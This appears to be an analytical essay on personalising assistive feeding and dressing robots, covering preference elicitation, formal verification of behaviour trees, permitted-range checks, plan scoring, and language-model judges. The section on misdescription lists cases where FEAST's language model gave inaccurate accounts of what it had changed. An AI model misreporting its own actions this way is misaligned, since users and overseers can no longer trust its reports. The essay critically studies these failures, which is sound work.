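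The same could be true of eating. Someone who ate quickly before an injury might want a robot's fork to approach slowly. Neither a recording of their old habits nor the request "feed me the way I used to eat" would give the right speed. But the students could say which ride they preferred after experiencing it, which is a good argument for letting people try a setting before the robot stores it, as Nanavati and colleagues' settings menu does.

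### Preferences that form when someone asks

Comparing methods by accuracy assumes that the user already has a preference that the robot can find. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often form a preference only when asked, and that it can depend on how they are asked.

In one of the experiments that Slovic reviews, visitors to a Las Vegas casino considered two bets:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Lose |
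|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. The researchers also asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic explains that people pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose, and more to the amount of money when they name a price.

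In a second experiment, people considered two road-safety programmes. When asked to choose one, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Another group filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally good, and judging by their answers, only 4% would have picked that programme.

A feeding robot could get contradictory answers in the same way. A diner choosing between two approaches might pick the gentler one, because gentleness is the obvious reason to prefer one. If asked to set the speed on a scale from 0 to 5, the same diner might think about how long dinner takes and choose something faster. Both answers would be honest, and the robot would have no good reason to treat one as the true preference and the other as a mistake.

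Some of these preferences also don't last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but the shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A robot that stores a preference someone states while choosing could still be following it long after they have stopped holding it.

Designers can test whether a person's answers are consistent by asking again at another time, with different wording, and with the options in a different order. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest these checks in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a study of people who rate AI models' answers. When the researchers left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

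Checking a care recipient's answers means asking them more questions, so gaining more confidence in the answers takes more of their effort. Repeating a question also won't reveal a consistent misunderstanding. A diner who always takes "speed" to mean the wait between bites will give the same answer every time, and the robot will keep adjusting the speed of its arm instead.

What people do also depends on the options in front of them, and often on the robot itself, so learning from behaviour has the same problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if people form their preferences partly through using a system, the system helps to produce the evidence it learns from. Someone who has used a feeding robot at medium speed for a month may come to prefer that speed because they are used to it.

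Slovic's argument applies mainly to complex or unfamiliar choices. The participant with the tracheostomy already had to eat slowly before anyone asked, and most adults know which foods they like. But few people have a settled view on how long a robot should wait before continuing by itself. Whitneck asked for 100 seconds and regretted it during the meal. For unfamiliar settings, an answer given after several meals is probably more useful than one given before the first. Shankar and colleagues' participants gave all their answers after watching videos.

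### Users who cannot speak

Everyone in Shankar and colleagues' study could speak or type. Their system coped with minor speech-recognition errors caused by mildly slurred speech, but the researchers don't know how it would handle more severe impairments. This is a serious gap for people with ALS, because more than 80% of them have difficulty communicating and most eventually can't speak at all, according to *Rehabilitation Interventions in Adults with Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*.

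Many people with ALS type with their eyes, by looking at letters on a screen. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024) say in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* that this usually yields fewer than 10 words a minute, while people can speak at up to 190. The feedback in Shankar and colleagues' study averaged 73 words, which would take more than seven minutes to type at 10 words a minute. The longest reply, at 226 words, would take about 23 minutes. The questionnaire would probably be much less tiring for these users, since they would only have to select answers.

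Language models can speed up the typing. In Cai and colleagues' system, the user types the first letter of each word and a model suggests whole sentences, so "ishpitb" can produce "I saw him play in the bedroom". Two people with ALS typed 29% to 60% faster with it than with ordinary word prediction. If a user went from 10 to 16 words a minute, a 60% gain, the average reply would still take about four and a half minutes.

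The suggestions also mean that the system is still guessing what the user wants, even when the user states a preference directly. The model offers the sentences it ranks as most likely, and these may not include an unusual request to a robot. The user can spell out more of the words, but a tired user might accept a suggestion that is nearly right.

Writing "Apple" with *Thrivaad*, another eye-controlled system, took about 43 seconds, or 18 with word prediction. That is acceptable for changing a setting before a meal, but far too slow for telling the robot to back away while the fork is moving.

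Yes-or-no questions are quicker, and *Management of Dysarthria in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* mentions eye-tracking devices for answering them. Five answers can distinguish up to 32 possibilities, so in principle they are enough to identify one of the 18 combinations of settings in Shankar and colleagues' study. But if the device misreads one answer in ten, it has a 59% chance of reading all five correctly, so the robot would need to show the user the result and ask at least one more question to confirm it.

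Signals that people give off without trying require the least effort. *Control Without Control* (2026) lists several that researchers have used with assistive robots, including gaze, posture, heart rate, sweating, and the brain's response to an error. It also says that much of this research doesn't include users' own views of the interaction, so there is little evidence on whether they feel in control of a robot that responds to these signals. A signal may also show that something is wrong but not what. A diner's heart rate could rise because the fork is moving too fast, because it is too close, or because the food is hot. A robot could use the signal to decide when to ask the user a yes-or-no question about the cause.

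## What can be inspected and checked before the robot moves

Besides accuracy, a reason to prefer one method over another is that the user knows what to expect from the robot. A user who has told the robot to move slowly knows what it should do next, but if the robot inferred this preference, the user may not know that it inferred anything. So it seems people should trust a stated preference more than a learned one.

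How easily people can check a preference before the robot moves depends more on how the robot stores it than on where it came from, though the source does affect whether the preference is right. If a robot infers from a few meals that a diner likes a slow approach and saves this as "speed: low", the diner can read the entry and an engineer can test it, just as if the diner had chosen it in a settings menu. But a company could train a neural network on thousands of explicit ratings, and nobody could read any user's wishes in the result.

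### Five forms

| Form | Example | What a user can read | What an engineer can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights | WAFFLE's timing network | Nothing | A few properties, mostly of small networks |
| Learned reward | Points lost for closeness and for delay | The points, if there are few of them | Little, without also analysing how the robot plans |
| Sentence | "Keeps fruit on the bed" | Everything | Nothing, until something turns it into actions |
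| Setting within a range | "Speed: medium" | Everything, if the name is clear | That the robot allows the value |
| Tree or program | "If approaching from the side, keep a large distance" | Short ones | Properties of every possible run |

A robot's behaviour can be hard to predict from its learned reward, even when the reward looks simple. Suppose a robot loses 2 points for every centimetre the fork comes inside a diner's preferred distance, and 1 point for every second of delay. The diner can read both numbers but can't tell from them how close the fork will come, because that depends on how much time the robot saves by moving closer. It will move a centimetre closer whenever that saves more than two seconds. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out that neither rewards nor demonstrations carry guarantees.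 A robot may collect reward in a way nobody intended, or copy its examples too closely to cope with anything new.

A preference written as a sentence is the easiest form for users to check, but the hardest for engineers. Anyone can object to "keeps fruit on the bed", but a model still has to turn the sentence into a plan, and the plan can be wrong even when the sentence is right, as it often was in Xu and colleagues' benchmark. Engineers could use another language model to assess whether the plan fits the sentence, but its assessment would not prove that it does.

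### Proving something about a network

Engineers can prove some properties of neural networks. They choose a range of inputs and a condition for the output, such as a maximum speed. A program then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range, or to find an input that violates it.

Researchers hold an annual contest for programs that verify neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem. The contest awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, presumably because a program that wrongly certifies a network is worse than no program. Even confirming a failure can be difficult, because the same network can give slightly different outputs on different software.

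The condition may be even harder to state for personalization. An engineer might want to prove that WAFFLE never moves the arm forward while the diner is chewing, but nobody can write down exactly which sensor readings count as chewing, which is largely why a network is needed to recognize it.

When there are few possible inputs, an engineer can try them all. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated drone on a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles. They trained two networks, one correct on all its training data and the other on 99.95% of it. Each network received four whole numbers giving the positions of the drone and its goal, so there were only 10,000 possible inputs. The researchers proved that both networks avoided every obstacle, but the second network's small remaining error could make the drone stop partway and stay there forever.

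WAFFLE's sensors can produce far too many combinations of readings for engineers to check them all. Engineers can instead put an ordinary program between a neural network and the motors to block any speed command above a limit. They can then prove that the robot will stay within the limit whatever the network's weights are, but not that it will do what the user wants.

### Checking every run of a tree

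Behaviour trees are easier to analyse. The robot repeatedly goes through the tree from the top, in passes called ticks. Each step returns success, failure or "running". A "sequence" carries out its steps in order, moving on only when each one succeeds. A feeding robot could use one to check that the diner is facing it, then that their mouth is open, and only then move the fork. A "selector" tries alternatives in order until one succeeds or is running.

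One of the care recipients whom Jenamani and colleagues interviewed said the robot should not try to feed them when they turned their head to look at something. An engineer can write this wish as a formula:

□(head turned → ¬ fork advances)

The box means "always", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". A program called a model checker explores every state the tree can reach and either confirms the formula or produces a sequence of events that violates it.

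Serbinowska and colleagues built BehaVerify, a tool that prepares behaviour trees for a model checker. It treats a whole tick as one change of state. On the researchers' benchmark, this let the checker handle a tree of 2,055 steps in about two seconds for one type of formula and two and a half minutes for another. The obvious method, which treats each visit to a step as a separate change, exceeded the five-minute time limit once the tree had 519 steps.

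The tool also found a flaw in a drone controller that other researchers had published. The drone was supposed to land when its battery became critical. But if it had already started a manoeuvre because the battery was low, the tree returned to that unfinished manoeuvre and skipped the check for a critical battery. Those researchers missed the flaw because the requirement they tested didn't mention the battery. A feeding robot could have a similar fault if it resumed a half-finished bite without checking again whether the diner had turned away.

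Other work tries to make such proofs easier to obtain. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents a tool that translates any behaviour tree into a model that engineers can check and the robot can then run. This reduces the risk of proving something about one version and running another. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) works in the opposite direction, starting with the requirement and building a tree that satisfies it. Such requirements can include measurements and times. For example, this one keeps the fork at least 6 centimetres from the mouth for the first ten seconds:

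□[0, 10] (distance ≥ 6)

A proof of this kind covers only a model of the robot. BehaVerify assumes that nothing around the robot changes during a tick. The formula about the turned head also relies on a camera to detect that the head has turned.

### How FEAST checks a change

FEAST uses a much simpler method, limiting what a request can change. After GPT-4o translates the request into edits, an ordinary program checks whether each new value is within a range the researchers chose beforehand. This check is static, meaning it happens before the robot runs the new settings.

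The program also rejects any added step outside the three permitted kinds, and it lets the arm retract only from a limited set of positions where the researchers have tried retracting it. When it rejects an edit, that part of the tree stays unchanged and FEAST reports the failure to the user.

The occupational therapist who tested FEAST asked for the mouth wiper to come within 3 centimetres of the face. FEAST rejected the request because that distance was outside one of these limits. It accepted "as close as possible", which it could satisfy while staying within the limit.

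These checks would work just as well on inferred preferences. If FEAST someday proposes settings based on earlier meals, as Whitneck suggested, its guesses can go through the same program as her requests. A poor guess might annoy her, but it couldn't take the robot outside the limits.

### 576 combinations or 300 trials

The tree for picking up food has so few settings that an engineer could list every combination. If the wait before the robot continues by itself is a whole number of seconds from 5 to 100, there are:

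3 speeds × 96 waits × 2 confirmation settings = 576 combinations

A list like this can reveal problems that FEAST misses because it checks each value separately. Someone might be safe with either high speed or no confirmation screens, but not with both. Those two settings appear together in 96 of the 576 combinations, and an engineer could rule out all 96 for that person.

Listing every combination of settings becomes impractical when settings in different trees affect each other. Two trees of this size together have 331,776 combinations, so a model checker would be more useful than a list.

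Testing alone gives much weaker assurance. If every trial has the same chance p of failing, the chance of n faultless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After three faultless trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on a robot's failure rate is 63%. So a robot that has learned a preference from three demonstrations and then performed perfectly three times could still fail more often than it succeeds. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 independent, faultless trials. In Whitneck's and Howe's meals at home, 70 of 76 attempts to deliver a bite succeeded. Even if all 76 had succeeded, they wouldn't count as 76 independent trials, because they came from only two people.

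Some testing is unavoidable whatever form the personalization takes. A list can show that "high" is one of three permitted speeds, but someone still has to test the arm at that speed. The list is easier to test because it has only three speeds, whereas a network may behave differently each time someone retrains it.

### Readable programs from a few examples

A robot can learn from examples and still store the result in a form people can inspect, as FEAST does with its gesture detectors. A user who wants to signal with a particular movement names it and describes it briefly, for example as "shaking my head from right to left". They record three to five examples of the gesture and three to five of movements that shouldn't count. GPT-4o then writes a short Python program that looks for the gesture in data from the robot's head tracker. FEAST runs the program on the recordings, and if it crashes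 or misclassifies one, GPT-4o can try up to three more times.

Some of the numbers in the program depend on the user's body, such as how far the head has to turn. GPT-4o proposes a range for each number. FEAST then tries ten values from each range, in every combination, and keeps the combination that classifies the recordings best. An engineer can see in the code, for instance, that the program responds when the head turns by 15 degrees. Most users can't read Python, but they can test the program. The arm moves to just outside their mouth without a utensil, and the screen shows whether the program has recognized the gesture.

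Jenamani and colleagues tested this with eight gestures, including a nod, three blinks in a row and holding the mouth open for five seconds. Three people without mobility limitations performed them while strapped into a wheelchair, and an occupational therapist compared their movements with recordings of the care recipients from the interviews. The researchers scored the detectors using a measure called F1:

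F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the proportion of detections that were real gestures, and R is the proportion of real gestures that the program detected. Detectors with personalized numbers scored 0.90, compared with 0.63 for detectors without them.

The researchers seem to have calculated these scores on the same recordings they used to build the detectors, so the scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work in everyday use. At home, the detectors for the two gestures Howe created each classified 83% of his recordings correctly, or about one mistake in six. A readable program can still be wrong often. But if it responds too easily, someone can find the number responsible and change it, which is rarely possible with a network's weights.

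### Asking the robot to explain itself

None of these checks shows a diner what the robot is about to do. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of a standard for this kind of transparency from the IEEE, an engineering association. The draft covers five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. It requires the information they receive to be honest, relevant to the causes of the robot's behaviour, and meaningful to them.

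The draft left level 5 for users undefined, so the description of it below comes from Jenamani and colleagues' account of the finished standard.

| Level for users | What it requires | What FEAST offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different situations | An instruction manual |
| 2 | Interactive training material or a simulation | Demonstration videos, and trying out new gestures on the robot |
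| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | Answers from a language model |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | Answers from a language model |
| 5 | Continuous explanation | Updates on the screen when something has changed |

The language model answers questions using the current behaviour trees and logs of the robot's actions, perceptions and failed safety checks. For level 5, FEAST checks for changes at fixed intervals and the model describes them, but the description appears only when no other page is open.

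Jenamani and colleagues assessed FEAST against the standard themselves. Their claim that FEAST meets level 2 is debatable because its videos aren't interactive, though its gesture tests are.

Whitneck and Howe rated the robot highly for adaptability and safety but thought its transparency could be better. This may be partly because they could ask it questions only from the page for choosing the next task. Howe had also set the robot to finish wiping his mouth when he held his head still, but with the wiper at his mouth he couldn't see the tablet to check what the robot was waiting for. He suggested adding a small display to the gripper or letting him ask aloud what he was supposed to do.

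Diners at a restaurant may want much less explanation than the standard's higher levels provide. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, six people with disabilities who need help with meals designed their ideal robot for eating out. They generally wanted beeps, lights or a simple display instead of speech, which would interrupt the conversation. One said the robot should "just beep", and another wanted a red, yellow and green light "so I know what it's about to do".

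The participants imagined a robot rather than eating with one, so they might change their minds after a few meals. Still, their wish for a signal before each movement is easy to reconcile with the IEEE levels. A robot can give longer explanations while the user chooses settings and a short warning before each movement during the meal.

The participants were also uncomfortable with a robot inferring diagnostic information about them. One thought it shouldn't know about their disabilities at all. Users can check a list of settings for anything they would rather the robot didn't store, but a network trained on someone's movements might reflect their impairment without anyone being able to tell.

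### Permitted but wrong

FEAST's checks can't detect when a permitted setting isn't what the user meant. At her first meal, Whitneck asked the robot to use its sensors to decide when a bite was finished, "but not for sips or face wiping", which she wanted to end with a button. FEAST instead set sips and face wiping to end automatically, which passed the checks because it was a permitted setting.

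The range itself can also be wrong for a particular body. The limits on distance and waiting time were too strict for Whitneck, which a user soon notices. A limit that is too loose is more dangerous because it may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. The permitted speeds include "high", even for someone with a tracheostomy.

FEAST already tailors some limits to the person. The researchers enter the table height for each new setting so that the arm doesn't go too low when it picks up food. They also use how far the user can move to define the zone in which the robot will accept a detected head. A clinician could set each user's permitted speeds and waits in the same way.

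A language model's explanation may also misdescribe the robot. These errors come from the logs of FEAST's evaluations:

- When Howe asked to end mouth wiping by holding his head still, FEAST reported that it would "keep the user's head still when wiping their mouth". The robot was only going to detect that he was still, but the message suggested that it would hold his head.
- When he asked for no ketchup on his apple, FEAST reported that it would dip apples only lightly. In fact it has a single dipping depth for all foods.
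- When FEAST misread the therapist's request to deliver bites without a signal, it reported that it would now feed them automatically, but it still waited for an open mouth. It gave the correct answer only when the therapist asked directly.
- FEAST told the therapist that the wiper could come no closer than 15 centimetres. At Whitneck's first meal, it had reported moving the wiper to "0.07 units", presumably 7 centimetres. Either the limits had changed or one of the messages was wrong, and a user would have had no way to tell which.

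Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but an occasional error may do more harm if users have stopped expecting errors. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. Their definition of transparency also excludes false information, so a robot isn't transparent while it is misdescribing itself, even if it can answer many questions.

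At least for confirming a change, an ordinary program can do the job without a language model by inserting the stored values into a fixed sentence, such as "Mouth wiping ends when you hold your head still for 5 seconds." The sentence may sound stilted, but it will match the setting, and Howe could have seen at once that the robot wasn't going to hold his head. This works only if the robot stores the preference in a form a program can put into words, such as a setting or a short tree, rather than in a network's weights.

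## Why scoring finished plans can fail to protect the user

FEAST checks each request against fixed limits before it changes anything. A robot can instead produce a whole plan and then have it scored. Jenamani and colleagues say that an earlier shoe-dressing system used "post-hoc scoring" and that this limits its use in safety-critical tasks, but they don't explain why. The term could mean that the robot scores several plans before executing any of them and chooses the best, or that a person scores a plan after the robot has executed it, so that later plans improve. These methods fail in different ways, so it matters which one the shoe-dressing robot used.

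### How the shoe-dressing robot plans

In *Adapting robot task planning to user preferences*, Canal, Alenyà and Torras describe a robot arm that approaches a seated person's foot, pushes the shoe on and lets go. It can perform each action at three speeds, with or without announcing it first, so every action has six versions.

To choose among them, the robot first asks how confident the person feels with it, from 0 to 10, and how comfortable they are now, from 0 to 5. It uses the answers to infer a speed and whether the person wants announcements. Canal and colleagues thought people would find such scores easy to give because nurses use similar ones to ask about pain.

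Each version of an action has a chance of success. Approaching the foot, for example, might have an 80% chance of success, a 15% chance that the person starts moving the foot and a 5% chance that they put it out of reach. The robot then adjusts the chance of success, P, to the person:

- If the version fits the inferred preferences, P becomes P + (1 − P)/3.
- If it doesn't, P becomes P − P/3.

80% rises to 87% for a version that fits and falls to 53% for one that doesn't, which also incurs penalty points. Before the arm moves, a planning program searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost.

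Once the shoe is on, the person rates their satisfaction from 0 to 10. The robot combines this rating with their initial confidence to get a feedback value between −5 and 5, which it uses to adjust the penalties. It also updates each action's chance of success according to what happened.

The system therefore uses penalties to score possible actions before execution and a satisfaction rating to score the session afterwards. Jenamani and colleagues' description fits the rating but leaves out the penalties, which let preferences shape even the first plan. Neither score forbids any action, so if slow approaches have failed often enough, the planner will choose a fast one even for a person who seemed to want a slow one.

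That flexibility is useful for the preferences Canal and colleagues studied, which were speed and announcements. In simulation, the robot recovered after wrongly inferring that someone wanted fast, silent movements when they wanted slow, announced ones. It also adapted when a simulated person stopped wanting announcements. The simulated people refused every action that didn't match their wishes exactly, but nothing the robot did could injure them. Canal and colleagues also had a real robot arm put a shoe on a person, moving slowly for safety, but only to show that the method could work.

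### A rating comes after the harm

A satisfaction rating can only improve what the robot does next. This is tolerable if the robot approached someone's foot too quickly and they pulled their foot away. But if it offers the next bite too soon to the interview participant with the tracheostomy, food could enter their airway before anyone gives a rating.

The shoe-dressing robot also learns partly by failing. After a failed action, the planner tends to choose the same version again, and the robot drops that version for the rest of the task only after three failures. Canal and colleagues reason that one or two failures might be the robot's fault rather than a sign that the person dislikes the action. A feeding robot that followed the same rule could make three frightening approaches to someone's face with a fork before dropping that version.

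It is also hard to tell which action a rating refers to, because the rating covers the whole session. The robot therefore applies it only to actions that succeeded. If someone pulls their foot away from a fast approach and later gives a low rating, the robot only lowers its estimate of how likely that approach is to work. The rating doesn't increase the penalty for the approach that frightened them.

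The update formula is also odd and may be a misprint. As printed, it adds a constant divided by the feedback value, so feedback of −5 changes the penalties only a fifth as much as feedback of −1. That would give the most dissatisfied users the least influence.

Good ratings can also mislead the robot, because people rate what happened rather than what could have happened. Suppose one way of delivering food has a 1% chance of making a diner choke on each bite. The diner still has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 bites without choking. If they rate those bites highly, the robot will become more likely to deliver food that way.

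One improvement is to collect feedback during the task. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a robot that changes its speed while dressing someone if they report discomfort to a chatbot. But the person has to feel discomfort before they can report it. Henry Evans would need about four seconds to type one word, and an arm moving at 10 centimetres a second would travel 40 centimetres in that time.

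### When none of the plans is safe

Scoring plans before execution avoids this delay, because the robot can reject a plan without trying it on anyone. However, the robot can only choose among the plans it has, so if they are all dangerous, the highest-scoring one will be too.

This happened in an experiment in Ramesh and Huang's *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026). The experiment used 15 simulated scenes in which a robot had to move objects, sometimes near something fragile. A vision-language model wrote 12 plans for each scene. A program discarded any plan that had the wrong format, named an object that didn't exist or required the arm to reach somewhere it couldn't. It then scored the remaining plans on softer criteria, including distance from fragile objects.

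In two of the 15 scenes, none of the 12 plans was safe, so no method of choosing among them could get more than 13 of the 15 scenes right, or 0.87. With plans from a different model, the same scoring method reached 0.93.

The robot could have refused to act in those two scenes. It went ahead because distance from fragile objects only affected a plan's score and wasn't a condition for accepting the plan. Ramesh and Huang count a refusal as safe but unsuccessful, so if the program had rejected every unsafe plan, safety would have risen from 0.87 to 1.00, while the share of scenes that the robot completed safely would have stayed at 0.87.

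If the robot refuses, a care recipient who is alone and thirsty has to wait for a drink. The robot would need to explain what it can't do and call someone who can help. But the harm from a late drink is usually much easier to put right than the harm from a drink that has gone into the lungs.

Generating more plans might also help, but only if the plans differ. One of the four models that Ramesh and Huang tested wrote identical plans in 13 of the 15 scenes, so it would probably have repeated the same mistake if asked for more.

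### Comfort can outweigh danger

Even when a safe plan is available, a combined score can favour a more dangerous one. Suppose a robot rates two plans for comfort and safety, each from 0 to 1:

| | Comfort | Safety | Sum | Product | Safety of at least 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 0.67 | No |
| Plan B | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.59 | 0.59 | Yes |

The robot chooses plan A whether it adds the ratings or multiplies them. With a minimum safety rating of 0.95, it rules out plan A before considering comfort, so it chooses plan B.

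Giving safety more weight fixes this example but not the general problem. If the robot squares the safety rating before multiplying, plan B scores higher than plan A, 0.59 to 0.47. But if plan B's comfort were 0.40, its score would drop to 0.39, below plan A's. However much weight safety gets in such a product, a safe plan that is uncomfortable enough will score lower than a dangerous one.

Ramesh and Huang use a more elaborate version of the product for plans that pass the hard checks:

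score = Σ w log p + Σ λ log c

Here p is a plan's rating on an ordinary criterion, c is its rating on a safety criterion, and w and λ are their weights. Adding logarithms ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the ratings, with each rating raised to the power of its weight. As c approaches zero, the score falls without limit, so a plan that nearly hits a fragile object does very badly. But the penalty at 0.70 is modest, and with equal weights plan A still beats plan B. (The paper prints a minus sign before the second sum, which would reward danger, but the text describes a penalty.)

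A language model chose the weights for each task, but the results were not measurably different from those with equal weights in any of the four areas Ramesh and Huang tested: secure code, competitive programming, questions about documents, and robot plans. Removing the extra safety penalty changed the results in only two of the 14 combinations of task and model.

Most of the benefit came from applying hard checks and then comparing several candidates, which raised one code-writing model's safety score by 0.28. The results for robots were much weaker. With the main model, the share of scenes completed safely rose from 0.80 to 0.87, a difference of one scene, and with another model it fell from 0.80 to 0.73. So the evidence for hard checks comes mainly from software, although the argument for them applies to robots too.

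A criterion can also raise the score of a less safe plan. In an early simulation, Ramesh and Huang found that smoother movements were less safe because they gave the arm's controller less time to settle, which raised the risk of contact. A designer could easily have scored smoother movements as both more comfortable and safer.

For the same reason, a safety floor should refer to something the robot can measure. If a floor of 0.95 meant a 95% chance of not hurting the diner on each bite, it would allow an injury every 20 bites on average. A minimum distance of 6 centimetres from the mouth is much easier to check.

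### A judge that is right 97% of the time

Many qualities of a plan are hard to measure, so developers often ask another language model to judge them. Shankar and colleagues did this to choose among the ten versions of each person's decision trees. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the judge because Gemini had written the trees, and a model may favour its own output.

The judge looks for three kinds of fault in each tree:

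- a question that doesn't ask about exactly one thing the robot can observe
- a question without distinct "yes" and "no" branches
- a path that doesn't end in a permitted setting

A tree starts with 5 points on each criterion and loses one per fault, down to a minimum of 1. Each person has three trees, for speed, notifications and distance, so a perfect score is 45. The system uses the highest-scoring of ten versions, but if none is perfect, it halts and asks a human to review them.

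To test the judge, Shankar and colleagues added faults to approved trees, producing 360 altered policies (sets of trees). The judge scored them with 96.94% accuracy. Its average error was 0.0306 points, the same as the proportion of wrong scores, so each wrong score was probably off by one point. That is a good result, but a one-point error matters a lot when it turns a 4 into a perfect 5.

But the judge's instructions are to score only the form of the trees and ignore their clinical content. If the model swapped the two distances in the rule about approaching from the user's side, the tree would still deserve full marks, even though the robot would come closer on the side where the user is uncomfortable. Shankar and colleagues had experts and therapists check the content separately, and rely on the robot's physical limits to prevent collisions. The 96.94% therefore doesn't measure how well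 a language model can recognize danger.

Suppose a different judge did assess danger and was wrong just as rarely. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. A robot makes a new plan for each of 90 bites a day, 20% of its plans are unsafe, and the judge is wrong about 3% of safe plans and 3% of unsafe ones:

- Unsafe plans that the judge accepts: 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.6% of all plans
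- Safe plans that the judge accepts: 0.80 × 0.97 = 77.6% of all plans
- Unsafe share of accepted plans: 0.6 / (0.6 + 77.6) = 0.77%

At 90 bites a day, that comes to about 250 unsafe bites a year. Many might cause no injury, but few people would accept a caregiver with that record.

Judging several plans at once doesn't necessarily help. If all ten candidates are unsafe and the judge's errors are independent, the judge has a 26% chance of accepting at least one. So a system that halts when no candidate passes will still sometimes go ahead with an unsafe plan.

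A language model can also criticize a plan before it is final. In *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics*, Khan, Andrev and colleagues (2025) describe SAFER, a system in which one model writes a plan, a second model, the critic, suggests safety improvements, and a judge counts violations of 15 safety criteria. They tested it on 40 simulated tasks, some of which required robots to work together. With GPT-4o, the critic reduced violations by 47%.

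The reduction was 77.5% with DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering. But Khan and colleagues compared this with GPT-4o without a critic, so some of the improvement probably came from the better model. Even with DeepSeek-R1, the judge counted an average of about 6 to 13 violations per task, depending on the scene. Current models would probably do better, but the count would still depend on a language model detecting every violation.

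### People move after the robot has planned

A plan that is safe when the robot scores it can become dangerous two seconds later if the person moves. By default, FEAST measures the position of the diner's head once and then moves the fork to a set distance from the mouth. A diner who jerks forward in a spasm could hit the approaching fork. The robot monitors its joints for unexpected forces, but this detects a collision only after it has begun. When FEAST instead places food inside the mouth, it tracks the head continuously and makes the arm yield to pressure.

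The shoe-dressing researchers had also worked on this problem. In *Joining high-level symbolic planning with low-level motion primitives* (2018), Canal, Pignat and colleagues combined a planner with movements that readjust when the user moves, so their robots didn't have to rely on scores alone.

SAFER uses a method called a control barrier function, which limits every command according to how close the robot is to danger. Suppose the arm must stay at least 10 centimetres from someone's face. Let h be the distance between them minus 10 centimetres, so that h is negative whenever the arm is too close. In the simplest version, the controller must always satisfy:

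dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is how fast h is changing, and γ sets how quickly the arm may use up the remaining space. If γ is 1 per second and the person is still, an arm 30 centimetres away may approach at up to 20 centimetres a second, but an arm 12 centimetres away may approach at no more than 2 centimetres a second. If the person then leans forward at 5 centimetres a second, the arm at 12 centimetres has to back away at 3 centimetres a second or faster. The controller chooses the permitted command closest to what the plan requires.

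In a demonstration with real robots, an arm that was about to pick up a spray can moved back when a person approached. Cameras located the person by tracking a helmet, which few people would want to wear while eating. The method needs accurate measurements of the person's position and an arm that can retreat quickly enough. A feeding robot can keep a minimum distance from the diner's eyes, but it has to reach the lips, so it needs a limit on force at the mouth.

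### Putting safety before the score

Designers can answer most of these objections by relying less on the score. The simplest way is to have the robot discard every plan that breaks a hard constraint, score the rest, and refuse to act if none are left. FEAST's permitted ranges do something similar for settings. But hard constraints cover only what someone has specified and the robot can measure. A robot might measure the size of a piece of chicken with its camera but be unable to tell whether this diner can swallow it.

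Another answer is to have a separate controller enforce safety while the robot moves. Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Interaction*, gave an early example. A user could ask the robot to hand over a screwdriver in a way that made it comfortable to grab. A language model turned the request into a sequence of actions, short programs that rated how well each movement fitted the request, and settings for a safety controller. The robot then looked for the movements that maximized:

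F₁Q₁ × F₂Q₂ × … × FₙQₙ

F is the estimated probability that a movement satisfies the user, and Q is the estimated probability that the robot can carry it out. Multiplying them avoids the need to choose weights for satisfaction and success, and it gives an impossible plan a score of zero however pleasant it would be. But a very pleasant plan can still make up for a lower chance of success, just as plan A's comfort made up for its lower safety.

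The user's protection comes from the controller, which Thumm and colleagues describe as provably safe. It has three modes. One guarantees that the arm stops before any contact, another slows the arm near people so that they can touch it, and the third keeps contact forces low by making the arm yield. The language model can choose a mode and one of several predefined groups of settings, but it can't remove the controller.

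Of the 18 people who worked with the robot, 83% agreed that it took their preferences into account and 94% preferred it to an earlier system. The safety claim depends on the proof, since these ratings only measure satisfaction. But the controller follows standards for industrial robots, and a force that is harmless to a factory worker might bruise a frail person. A feeding robot also couldn't use the mode that prevents all contact while putting a fork in someone's mouth.

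Developers can also train planners to produce fewer unsafe plans. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on plans that a program had verified, then had them practise on new problems while the program scored their attempts. Any plan that broke a safety rule scored lower than a safe plan that failed to reach its goal, so a model couldn't make up for breaking a rule by finishing the task. The program gave these scores during training, when a bad plan couldn't hurt anyone, whereas a person's rating of a real meal comes too late to prevent harm.

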